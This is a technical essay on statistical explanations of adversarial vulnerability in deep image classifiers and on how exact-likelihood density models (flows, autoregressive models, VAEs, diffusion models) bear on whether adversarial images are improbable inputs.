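# Statistical explanations of adversarial vulnerability in deep networks, and what density models can show about them

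## What needs explaining, and where the cause could lie

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately to make a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, give a wrong answer. The classifiers discussed here are mostly deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. These networks label ordinary photographs very accurately but fail on altered copies that a person cannot tell from the originals. Researchers have known this since 2013 and still disagree about the reason. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe the phenomenon's origins as mysterious in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

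Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it assign a wrong label they had chosen. In the examples they printed, that label was "ostrich", and AlexNet classified every altered photograph as one. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

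Random noise does much less harm than changes tailored to the classifier. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy (standard deviation 1) that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% right. Tailored changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to 0%. The puzzle is why nearly every image has some direction in which a tiny step causes an error, when much larger random steps often don't.

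### Measuring the change and the damage

A colour image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually measure a change to this list by its ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use.

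The two measures allow quite different attacks. Under the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every number by up to eight brightness steps, which gives a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change one number by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over two steps each.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is an upper bound, since a better attack may exist. For example, one CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, and a stronger attack later lowered the figure to 73.10%.

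Salvatore and colleagues tested a conventionally trained network that had 94.78% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The main remedy is adversarial training, which repeatedly generates images perturbed to fool the current network and trains it to label them correctly. Using this method and 300 million synthetic images, the model at the top of RobustBench in April 2026 reached 93.68% ordinary and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. For ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a robust model with 78.80% ordinary and 62.12% robust accuracy, and finds that adversarially trained networks have considerably lower ordinary accuracy than conventional networks of the same design. Adversarial training has thus reduced vulnerability without eliminating it, and any explanation ought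 to account for the accompanying loss of ordinary accuracy.

### The best possible classifier

Statistical explanations start from the data distribution, the probability law that produces inputs and their labels. It combines the prior $p(y)$, which is how common class $y$ is, with the class density $p(x|y)$, which is how probability spreads over the inputs in that class. Someone who knew both could classify an input by picking the class with the largest product $p(x|y)\,p(y)$. This rule is called the Bayes-optimal classifier, and no other rule has higher ordinary accuracy.

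Suppose, for example, that each input is a single measurement $x$. Class A follows a normal distribution centred at −2, class B follows one centred at +2, both have standard deviation 1, and the classes are equally common. The two densities cross at 0, so the best rule answers B for positive $x$ and A otherwise. It misclassifies the 2.3% of inputs that fall on the wrong side of 0. If A were nine times as common as B, classifying an input as B would require stronger evidence, and the threshold would move up to 0.55.

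In the equal case, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can push any input within 0.5 of the threshold across it, which lowers the optimal rule's accuracy from 97.7% to 93.3%. This loss comes entirely from how much probability lies near the boundary, not from a network or a training set. In some distributions nearly all of the probability lies there, so even the optimal classifier is vulnerable.

### Three definitions that usually agree

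So far "a wrong answer" has passed as obvious. It isn't quite. Write $h$ for the classifier, $c$ for the true label, $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for the perturbed one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions according to what $h(x')$ has to differ from:

| Definition | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
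| Prediction change | $h(x') \neq h(x)$ | the classifier's answer changes |
| Corrupted instance | $h(x') \neq c(x)$ | the answer differs from the original's true label |
| Error region | $h(x') \neq c(x')$ | the answer differs from the perturbed input's own true label |

The three definitions coincide if the classifier labels the original input correctly and the perturbation does not change the true label. Both conditions nearly hold for photographs and small perturbations, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

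For a perfect classifier, the error-region definition gives a different result from the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Suppose the true label is "positive" exactly when $x > 0$, and the classifier computes exactly that. Moving an input from 0.3 to −0.2 changes the prediction, so the new input is an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition. It is also one under the corrupted-instance definition, because the new prediction differs from the original input's true label. It is not one under the error-region definition, because the classifier correctly labels −0.2 as negative. A perfect classifier has no error region, so its robustness under that definition is infinite, however close its inputs lie to the boundary.

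The disagreement can also run the other way. Diochnos and colleagues worked out the case of random strings of bits where both the truth and the classifier are "AND" rules, which answer yes only if certain bits are all 1. Say the truth depends on 2 bits and the classifier demands 100. Changing the classifier's answer then takes about 50 bit flips on average, which looks very robust. Reaching an input that it gets wrong takes at most 3. (It is a bad classifier, already wrong on about a quarter of inputs, and prediction change takes no notice of that.)

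They recommend the error-region definition as the default. It is unsuitable for asking whether an optimal classifier is vulnerable, because if the optimal answer counts as the truth everywhere, that classifier has no errors by definition. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) therefore counts changes of prediction instead. Benchmarks compute robust accuracy by comparing the classifier's answer on the perturbed input with the original input's label, so it is a corrupted-instance measure.

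### Pockets and linearity

When Szegedy and colleagues reported their discovery of adversarial examples, they tentatively suggested that deep networks are highly nonlinear functions and that adversarial examples might occupy "pockets" of very low probability. These pockets would be so rare that a test set never contains a point from one, yet so densely scattered that every test image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers correctly except on the rationals. A randomly drawn real number is irrational with probability one, so random testing would reveal no errors, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. The same paper points out that nobody had proposed a mechanism by which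 training would produce such a strange function.

The original experiments also showed that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made against one network often fool another. Digits altered to fool one small network raised a second network's error to 20.3%, while larger random noise left that error at 0%. Some examples transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. If the pockets were accidents of a wildly nonlinear fit, two networks would be unlikely to share them.

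Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the explanation around and blamed too much linearity. Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results into a score $w \cdot x$, and answers according to whether the score passes a threshold. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget raises each pixel by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way:

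$$w \cdot x' - w \cdot x = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 3,072 pixel values, weights of magnitude 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the deliberate change moves the score by 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and move it by about 0.017, some 55 times less. For a photograph of 224 × 224 colour pixels (150,528 numbers) and weights of the same size, the deliberate change moves the score by 47, although the largest change to any pixel is still 8/255.

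For a deep network, the fast gradient sign method replaces the weights with the gradient, the slope of the network's training loss with respect to each pixel, and changes each pixel by ε according to the gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues first tried it on a purely linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, which left the digits legible, the error rose to 99%. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When they moved further along the gradient direction, they found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches, which is hard to reconcile with fine pockets. They also used linearity to explain transfer, arguing that models trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so the same direction harms them all. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose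 the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

The linear account, in its strict form, predicts that an image and its adversarial version fall in the same linear piece of the network, which can be tested because the networks in question are piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they don't, and that the network is markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. I don't think this invalidates the arithmetic, since a function can pass through many pieces and still increase steadily, but "too linear" is at best a loose description of deep networks.

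The growth with dimension is also weaker evidence than it first seems, because ordinary scores can grow too. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two tasks in which all pixels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In one task, the true label depends on whether the first pixel exceeds 1/2. In the other, it depends on whether the sum of all the pixels exceeds half its maximum. Each task has a perfect linear classifier. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, an attacker can flip the first classifier's output only when the first pixel lies within 8/255 of 1/2, which happens for 6.3% of inputs. The sum of 3,072 such pixels has a standard deviation of 16, and the attacker can move it by 96, which is enough to flip the second classifier's output on practically every input. The tasks have the same inputs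 and dimension, and both classifiers are linear, so the difference in vulnerability comes from how the label depends on the pixels, which is a property of the data distribution.

### Where the cause could lie

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much data; there is enough data, but finding one is computationally intractable; or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The last two both concern how a classifier is learned from the data, so the cause could lie in three places.

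It could lie in the distribution itself, if classes sit so close together that every accurate rule has a boundary near most inputs. It could lie in the finite sample, if a robust rule exists but the training images don't contain enough information to identify it. Or it could lie in the network and its training, if the information is there and the procedure ends up with a fragile rule anyway. These can add up. Let $R(h)$ be the robust error of a trained network (one minus its robust accuracy), $R^*$ the lowest robust error of any rule whatever, and $R_n$ the lowest that any learning method, however slow, could expect to reach from $n$ examples. Then

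$$R(h) = R^* + (R_n - R^*) + (R(h) - R_n),$$

with one term for each place. The dispute is over their sizes.

Bubeck and colleagues note that people seem to classify photographs robustly with few errors, which is some evidence that $R^*$ is small for photographs. They also show that the last term can be large because a robust classifier can be too hard to compute. They construct a task where an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a modest number of examples determines a robust one, but finding the robust one takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm that works from averages over the data, as most training methods do. This shows that such tasks exist, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, writing in June 2026, still leave open whether adversarial vulnerability comes mainly from geometry and data or from network architecture.

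Two kinds of experiment can separate these causes. One keeps the distribution and changes the classifier. If some classifier is both accurate and robust on the same data, the distribution can't be what makes the others fragile. Richardson and Weiss ran this test on synthetic faces, some smiling and some not. The average perturbation needed to change a classifier's answer had Euclidean length 3.14 for the optimal classifier, 0.86 for a convolutional network (the usual design for images), and 2.23 for a support vector machine (an older method that looks for a boundary with a wide margin) trained on the same faces. On that distribution, most of the network's weakness must come from the network and its training.

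The other experiment keeps the network design and training recipe and changes the distribution. Ding and colleagues pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 towards black or white in stages, leaving the objects recognisable, and retrained at each stage. Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the ordinary accuracy of the same adversarially trained networks fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. A reversible change like this cannot alter the lowest achievable ordinary error, because a classifier can undo it first, but it can alter robust error, because it stretches some distances between images while the perturbation budget stays fixed. Distance between classes doesn't fully determine robustness, since three variants of MNIST with equal distances between classes had robustness scores of 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%.

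Neither experiment can be conclusive on real images. Even if every classifier anyone tries is fragile, a robust one may still exist. And when robust accuracy rises after a change to the data, we can't tell whether the best achievable robust accuracy has risen or the network has come closer to it. Ding and colleagues concede that they don't know how far their trained networks are from the optimum.

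Using a distribution with a known density removes much of this difficulty. The experimenter can compute the optimal classifier, attack it directly, and compare other classifiers with it. The experimenter can also draw unlimited training examples, and so can change the sample size while keeping everything else fixed. Richardson and Weiss trained on up to a million images and saw no significant gain in the convolutional network's robustness. Finally, the experimenter can change one property of the classes, such as how much they vary in some direction, and recompute the optimum.

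Nobody knows the density of natural photographs. Researchers can work around this by fitting an exact-likelihood model to each class of real images and drawing new images from the fitted models. An exact-likelihood model computes the probability density it assigns to any image, and the fitted models are, by construction, the true distribution of the new images. The faces above came from such models, and Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that they look somewhat blurred. How well the results of such an experiment apply to real photographs depends on how much of the photographs' structure the fitted density captures.

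## Models that compute the density of an image

A density model takes an image and returns a number $p(x)$. These numbers must add up to 1 over all possible images (or integrate to 1, if pixel values are continuous), which makes density models hard to build. Any network can output a positive score for each image, but turning the scores into a density means dividing them by their total over all possible images, and there are about $10^{7398}$ of these at CIFAR-10 size. Exact-likelihood models don't need to compute this total, because their design guarantees that it equals 1.

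### Three ways to get an exact value

An autoregressive model goes through the image one pixel value at a time. The chain rule of probability splits the joint probability of all $d$ values into a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

For each factor, a network takes in the earlier values and outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible next values. These probabilities add up to 1. In an image of two pixels, each black or white, the network might give white a probability of 0.6 for the first pixel, and for the second pixel 0.9 after white and 0.2 after black. Multiplying the factors gives probabilities of 0.54 for white-white, 0.06 for white-black, 0.08 for black-white and 0.32 for black-black, which total 1. PixelCNN, a widely used autoregressive model that researchers have also applied to adversarial images, multiplies 3,072 factors for a CIFAR-10 image.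 Its pixel values are whole numbers, so the product is a probability rather than a density.

A normalizing flow uses an invertible network $f$ to match each image $x$ to a point $z = f(x)$ in simple noise, usually independent standard normal values with density $p_0$. The density of the image is the density of the noise at $f(x)$, corrected for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$:

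$$p(x) = p_0(f(x)) \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

The Jacobian matrix $\partial f/\partial x$ contains the slope of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ multiplies small volumes. For example, in one dimension, $f(x) = x/2$ maps an interval of width 2 to an interval of width 1. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density is half as high on the wider one, and $p(x) = \tfrac12\, p_0(x/2)$.

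For a general matrix, as Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows*, point out, the cost of the determinant grows with the cube of the dimension. Flows therefore use maps with a convenient Jacobian. A two-dimensional version of the layer in TarFlow, a recent flow from Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, is

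$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_2 - \mu(x_1)}{e^{\alpha(x_1)}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\alpha$ can be networks of any complexity. Since they depend only on $x_1$, which passes through unchanged, anyone who knows $z$ can recover $x_1$ first and then $x_2$. Let $\mu(x_1) = 3x_1$ and $e^{\alpha(x_1)} = 2^{x_1}$. The point $x = (1, 4)$ goes to $z = (1, 0.5)$, and the Jacobian there is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1.85 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

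The Jacobian's determinant is 0.5 whatever the lower-left entry is, because the upper-right entry is 0. The noise density at $(1, 0.5)$ is 0.0852, so $p(x) = 0.0852 \times 0.5 = 0.0426$. A full model stacks many such layers, reorders the values between them, and adds the logarithms of the determinants.

The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) is much simpler. Each component $k$ produces an image by taking a mean image $\mu_k$, adding a few fixed patterns (the columns of a matrix $A_k$) with random normal weights, and adding a little independent noise to each pixel. The component is then a Gaussian with covariance $K_k = A_k A_k^\top + D_k$, where the diagonal matrix $D_k$ holds the noise variances. If component $k$ supplies a share $\pi_k$ of the images, the density is

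$$p(x) = \sum_k \frac{\pi_k}{(2\pi)^{d/2} |K_k|^{1/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (x-\mu_k)^\top K_k^{-1} (x-\mu_k)\right).$$

For CIFAR-10 images, $K_k$ has over nine million entries, but with ten patterns per component, a standard matrix identity reduces computing its inverse and determinant to operations on 10 × 10 matrices.

Most of an MFA's behaviour is visible in two dimensions. If a single component has standard deviation 1 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, a step of 0.3 from the centre lowers the density by about 4% along the wide direction and divides it by 90 along the narrow one. Richardson and Weiss built their synthetic faces from MFA models.

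### Bounds, and when a diffusion model does better

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also starts from random hidden values $z$, but it uses a network to turn them into an image. The density is an integral over all hidden values, $p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$, and nobody can compute it for a deep network. A second network, $q(z|x)$, guesses which hidden values could have produced $x$, and the guess yields a lower bound:

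$$\log p(x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z) + \log p(z) - \log q(z|x)\big].$$

A VAE computes a lower bound on an image's log density under the model. The gap between the two shrinks as the encoder better approximates the posterior over the latent variables. Because the gap can differ from image to image, a VAE may give the higher bound to the image with the lower density.

Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise from images at many noise levels. They generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) reviews the ways of getting a likelihood from such a model. One is an exact formula for $\log p(x)$ in terms of the average squared error of the best possible denoiser at every noise level. A trained denoiser makes larger errors than the best possible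 one, so using its errors in the formula gives only a bound on $\log p(x)$.

A diffusion model gives an actual likelihood if it generates images without randomness, by following a differential equation called the probability flow ODE. The equation moves each point with a velocity $v(x,t)$ computed from the denoiser. Following it forwards turns an image into noise, and following it backwards turns the noise into the same image. The model has in effect become a normalizing flow with infinitely many tiny layers, and the sum of log-determinants becomes an integral:

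$$\log p(x) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot v(x_t, t)\, dt.$$

Here $x_T$ is the point that $x$ reaches at the highest noise level $T$, and $\nabla \cdot v$ is the rate at which nearby points spread apart. The result is the density of the images that this equation generates, up to numerical error, since programs solve the equation in finite steps and usually estimate $\nabla \cdot v$ with random probes. Guth and colleagues note that this result matches the denoising bound for the same network only if the network's densities at different noise levels are consistent with each other, and that in practice the choice of method can change the result by up to 0.5 bits per dimension.

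### Bits per dimension

Researchers report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which for an image with $d$ pixel values is

$$-\frac{1}{d}\log_2 P(x).$$

Lower numbers mean higher likelihood. A model that gave every possible image the same probability would score 8, since each pixel value has 256 possibilities. The number is also the length, in bits per pixel value, of the shortest code for the image under the model.

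Flows output densities, which must first be converted to probabilities. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, one brightness step is about 1/256 wide, so the conversion adds 8 bits per dimension. A continuous model could raise its score without limit by putting ever narrower spikes on the 256 values that occur. To prevent this, researchers add uniform noise one step wide to the training images, a procedure called dequantization.

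Dividing an image's log-likelihood by its number of dimensions, $d$, makes large differences look small. On CIFAR-10, a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension is 307 bits for the whole image, or a factor of about $10^{92}$ in probability.

### Dense does not mean probable

Probability is density multiplied by volume, and in high dimensions the volume usually matters more. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, about $10^{667}$ times the density at a typical sample. Yet samples practically never fall near the origin. Their distance from it is close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, and 95% of them lie between 54.0 and 56.8, because there is so much more volume at that distance than near the origin. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian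 centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density even though no sample looks like it.

The region where samples fall is called the typical set. It contains the points whose negative log-density is within a small margin of the entropy, which is the average negative log-density. An image can be outside the typical set because its density is too low or too high.

Density also depends on the coordinates. If a measurement $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$, then 0.9 has nine times the density of 0.1. Recording the same measurement as $z = x^4$ loses no information, but it reverses this ranking. The change-of-variables formula gives the new density as $1/(2x^2)$, which is 50 at the point that was 0.1 and about 0.62 at the point that was 0.9.

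Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, considered densities that are positive everywhere on a convex region. They proved that for practically any positive score assigned to the points, some continuous and invertible change of coordinates makes each point's new density equal to its score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Pixel values are one coordinate system among many, and cameras and file formats already apply transformations of this kind. Whether an image has low density therefore depends partly on how someone chose to store images.

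The ratio of two densities at the same point doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh also note, because the volume correction multiplies both densities and cancels. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses only such ratios, so its answers are the same in any coordinates. Using densities to choose between classes is therefore better justified than using them to decide whether an image is normal.

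### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Before 2018, many researchers expected a good density model to assign low density to unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, then a leading flow model. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower score means a higher density. Over a whole image, this difference makes the density of a typical house-number image about $10^{994}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Images of a single flat colour had an even higher density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

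PixelCNN, a VAE and an average over five separately trained Glow models all gave the same result. A Glow trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing did assign higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing (1.83 against 2.96 bits per dimension, where lower means higher density). Although the 2018 model assigned high density to house numbers, it never generated an image resembling one.

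One explanation is that the house-number images have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they sit in the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues showed, with a second-order approximation, that a version of Glow with a constant volume correction would assign higher likelihood to the less varied dataset whatever its weights. They also raised the likelihood of images by fading them towards grey.

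Volume explains why the effect is so large. Guth and colleagues consider a mixture of two classes, each spread evenly over its own region. If class $i$ has frequency $f_i$ and its region has characteristic width $r_i$, then its density $p_i$ satisfies roughly

$$-\log p_i = d \log r_i - \log f_i.$$

The effect of a region's width on its density compounds with each dimension, while the effect of how often images come from it stays the same. If one region is 10% narrower than another in each of 3,072 dimensions, and only one image in a million comes from it, its images still have over $10^{134}$ times the density of images from the wider region. A model can thus give house numbers a huge density but almost no probability, which would also explain why it never generates one. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, make a similar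 argument for data near low-dimensional surfaces, where density can be very large even though the total probability is tiny.

If this is right, checking whether an image is in the typical set should work better than checking for low density. It does in several of the hard cases, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that for the same pair of datasets, the typicality test could succeed with one kind of model and fail with another. The result therefore depends on the model as well as on the geometry of the data. Different kinds of models also seem to assign higher density to plain images. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by density under many independently trained networks of different kinds, and images with smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas consistently ranked highest. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024)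 notes that likelihood correlates with how well ordinary compression programs shrink an image.

It is unclear how much of the paradox is a mistake in the models and how much is a correct property of densities, since an image that needs few bits to describe may well have a high true density. The problem has persisted as models have improved. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) still treats it as a common failure of flows, and corrects the ranking by perturbing inputs more strongly the less they resemble stored training images.

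### Small perturbations move the likelihood too

A density model is itself a deep network, so an attacker can search for small changes that move its output. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, did this for Glow on CIFAR-10, using the standard gradient-based attack with the likelihood in place of the classification loss. These are the average results in bits per dimension, with the ℓ∞ budget in brightness steps:

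| Budget | Ordinary training | Training on clean and attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 |

With a change of two brightness steps, which nobody would notice, the ordinary model already scores worse than the 8 bits of a model that assigns the same probability to every possible image. The score also depends heavily on the direction of the change. For another flow, a Real NVP trained on faces, random noise of 8 steps raised the score from 2.9 to 5.8, while an attack of the same size raised it to 24.9.

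Some of this sensitivity may reflect the true density of images. Pope and colleagues showed that, for a Gaussian, a step of length $\varepsilon$ from the centre lowers the log-density most along the direction in which the data vary least. The drop is $\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in that direction. In the MFA example above, a step of 0.3 along the narrow direction divides the density by 90, and this drop is correct because the model is the true distribution. If real photographs vary very little in some directions, their true density must also fall steeply along them.

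Pope and colleagues also ran the reverse attack, starting from images of pure random noise and changing each value by at most 8 steps to raise the likelihood. The results still looked like noise, but one of them scored 4.2 bits per dimension, close to the range of ordinary photographs. This is harder to excuse than the first attack, because the true density of photographs is unlikely to have such peaks among noise images. The table's last column shows the effect of a remedy, training on clean and attacked images in equal parts, which worsens the score on clean images by only 0.2 bits. Glow becomes much more stable with this small loss, which suggests that much of its steepness came from the model and not from the photographs.

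### Newer models, and how close they come to the truth

Glow is now an old model. TarFlow cuts the image into patches and applies the layer described above to whole patches, with a transformer (the network design behind language models) computing the shift and scale of each patch from the earlier ones. It then reverses the order and repeats. Zhai and colleagues reported 2.99 bits per dimension on ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, the first score below 3:

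| Model | Kind | Bits per dimension | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (2018) | flow | 3.81 | exact density |
| Very Deep VAE (2021) | VAE | 3.52 | bound |
| Sparse Transformer (2019) | autoregressive | 3.44 | exact probability |
| Variational diffusion model (2021) | diffusion | 3.40 | bound |
| Guth and colleagues (2025) | energy model | 3.36 | estimate |
| Flow matching (2023) | ODE | 3.31 | exact up to numerical error |
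| TarFlow (2024) | flow | 2.99 | exact density |

The ranking is less precise than it looks from the decimal places. Guth and colleagues point out that this dataset exists in two versions, which accounts for a difference of about 0.3 bits, and that converting continuous values to discrete ones can account for another 0.1 to 0.5 bits.

Such a model has another limitation for studying adversarial examples. The TarFlow that scored 2.99 could not generate sensible images, because sampling kept running into numerical problems. To get good images, Zhai and colleagues trained other versions on photographs with added Gaussian noise, then removed the noise from the samples in a separate step. The best noise level had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 6 brightness steps, which is nearly as large as the usual attack budget of 8. These versions therefore compute an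 exact density for noisy images, a density that is smoothed at the scale of adversarial perturbations, and they don't provide one for the denoised images.

TarFlow's successor has the same difficulty. Chen, Gu and colleagues (*Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, 2026) trained one flow on a range of noise levels and removed the noise from its samples in several steps, which gave better pictures. They still had to stop at a minimum noise level. Below it, training becomes unstable because the likelihood has no upper limit close to the thin region where photographs lie.

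Guth and colleagues trained a network to output $-\log p$ directly. They matched its slope with respect to the image, as diffusion models do, and also its slope with respect to the noise level. Matching the second slope makes the densities at all noise levels consistent with each other. At very high noise the distribution is nearly a known Gaussian, which fixes the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The network computes $-\log p$ for 50,000 images in 12 seconds, compared with over three hours for an ordinary diffusion network. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) has since extended the method to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

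The densities the network computed for greyscale ImageNet test pictures of 64 × 64 pixels differ by a factor of up to $10^{14{,}000}$. In a Gaussian of the same dimension, the standard deviation of the log-density would be only about 20 powers of ten. Small objects on blank backgrounds have the highest densities, and pictures full of fine texture have the lowest. Since both kinds of picture are in the dataset, the low-density ones must occupy a correspondingly larger volume. The number of directions in which a picture can vary also differs widely, from nearly all 4,096 for dense textures to far fewer for simple pictures, so photographs don't lie near a surface of any one dimension. Guth and colleagues present these results as evidence against concentration of measure, but the spread of density values doesn't settle whether almost all photographs lie a short distance from any sizeable set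 of photographs, which is the kind of concentration that bears on adversarial examples.

Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images, and both gave nearly the same density to each image, so the values don't depend much on which photographs were used for training. The networks could still share a bias, and the common tendency to give simple images higher density makes this a real possibility. Guth and colleagues don't guarantee that their method finds the true density, and they warn that nothing constrains the estimate away from the data. The small disagreement between the two networks is a factor of about $10^{41}$ for a whole image, which is negligible next to $10^{14{,}000}$ but far too large for the values to show how common different kinds of image are.

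An exact likelihood is exact only for the model's own distribution. For a model density $p_\theta$ and a true density $p^*$, the average score on new images is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the images and the KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the true density and the model's. A better score means a smaller divergence, but nobody knows $H$ for photographs, so nobody knows how much divergence is left. Later models can only show how wrong earlier ones were. TarFlow beat Glow by 0.82 bits per dimension. Even if half a bit of that came from differences in procedure, Glow, whose likelihoods were always exact, underestimated the density of a typical test image by a factor of at least $2^{3{,}900}$.

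## Whether adversarial examples are improbable inputs

Adversarial images may fool classifiers because they are unlike anything in the training data. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed in *PixelDefend* that even a tiny perturbation moves an image from regions where natural images are probable into regions where the classifier has had almost no training data. They compared this mismatch between training and test inputs, called covariate shift, to training a network on handwritten digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

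The explanation rests on two premises:

1. Adversarial images have low density under the data distribution.
2. Classifiers are unreliable where training data are scarce.

If both are true, classifiers should make errors on adversarial images. The explanation doesn't require the finely scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined, since the training data could poorly cover everything a short distance from natural images. Song and colleagues thought it would also explain transfer, because classifiers trained on the same images have the same gaps in coverage, so one altered image can fool several of them.

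### The likelihood of attacked images

Testing the first premise requires a density model. Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN, the autoregressive model described earlier, on clean CIFAR-10 images. They perturbed test images by at most 8 brightness steps per pixel value and compared the likelihoods PixelCNN assigned to the clean and perturbed versions. One perturbation was random noise, and the other four were attacks on a ResNet, a standard deep image classifier: the fast gradient sign method, a version that repeats it in small steps, and two methods (DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner) that look for the smallest change that causes an error. All five perturbations lowered the likelihoods, even though PixelCNN's training involved neither the attacks nor the ResNet.

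Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, confirmed the result with a PixelCNN. Clean test images averaged 3.02 bits per dimension, where a higher score means a lower likelihood. Of the attacked images, 99.7% scored above 4.68, compared with 1% of the clean ones. A CIFAR-10 image that scores 4.68 is about $10^{1535}$ times less probable under the model than one that scores 3.02.

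To turn likelihoods into a statistical test, Song and colleagues ranked each new image against the training set. If $T$ of the $N$ training images have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

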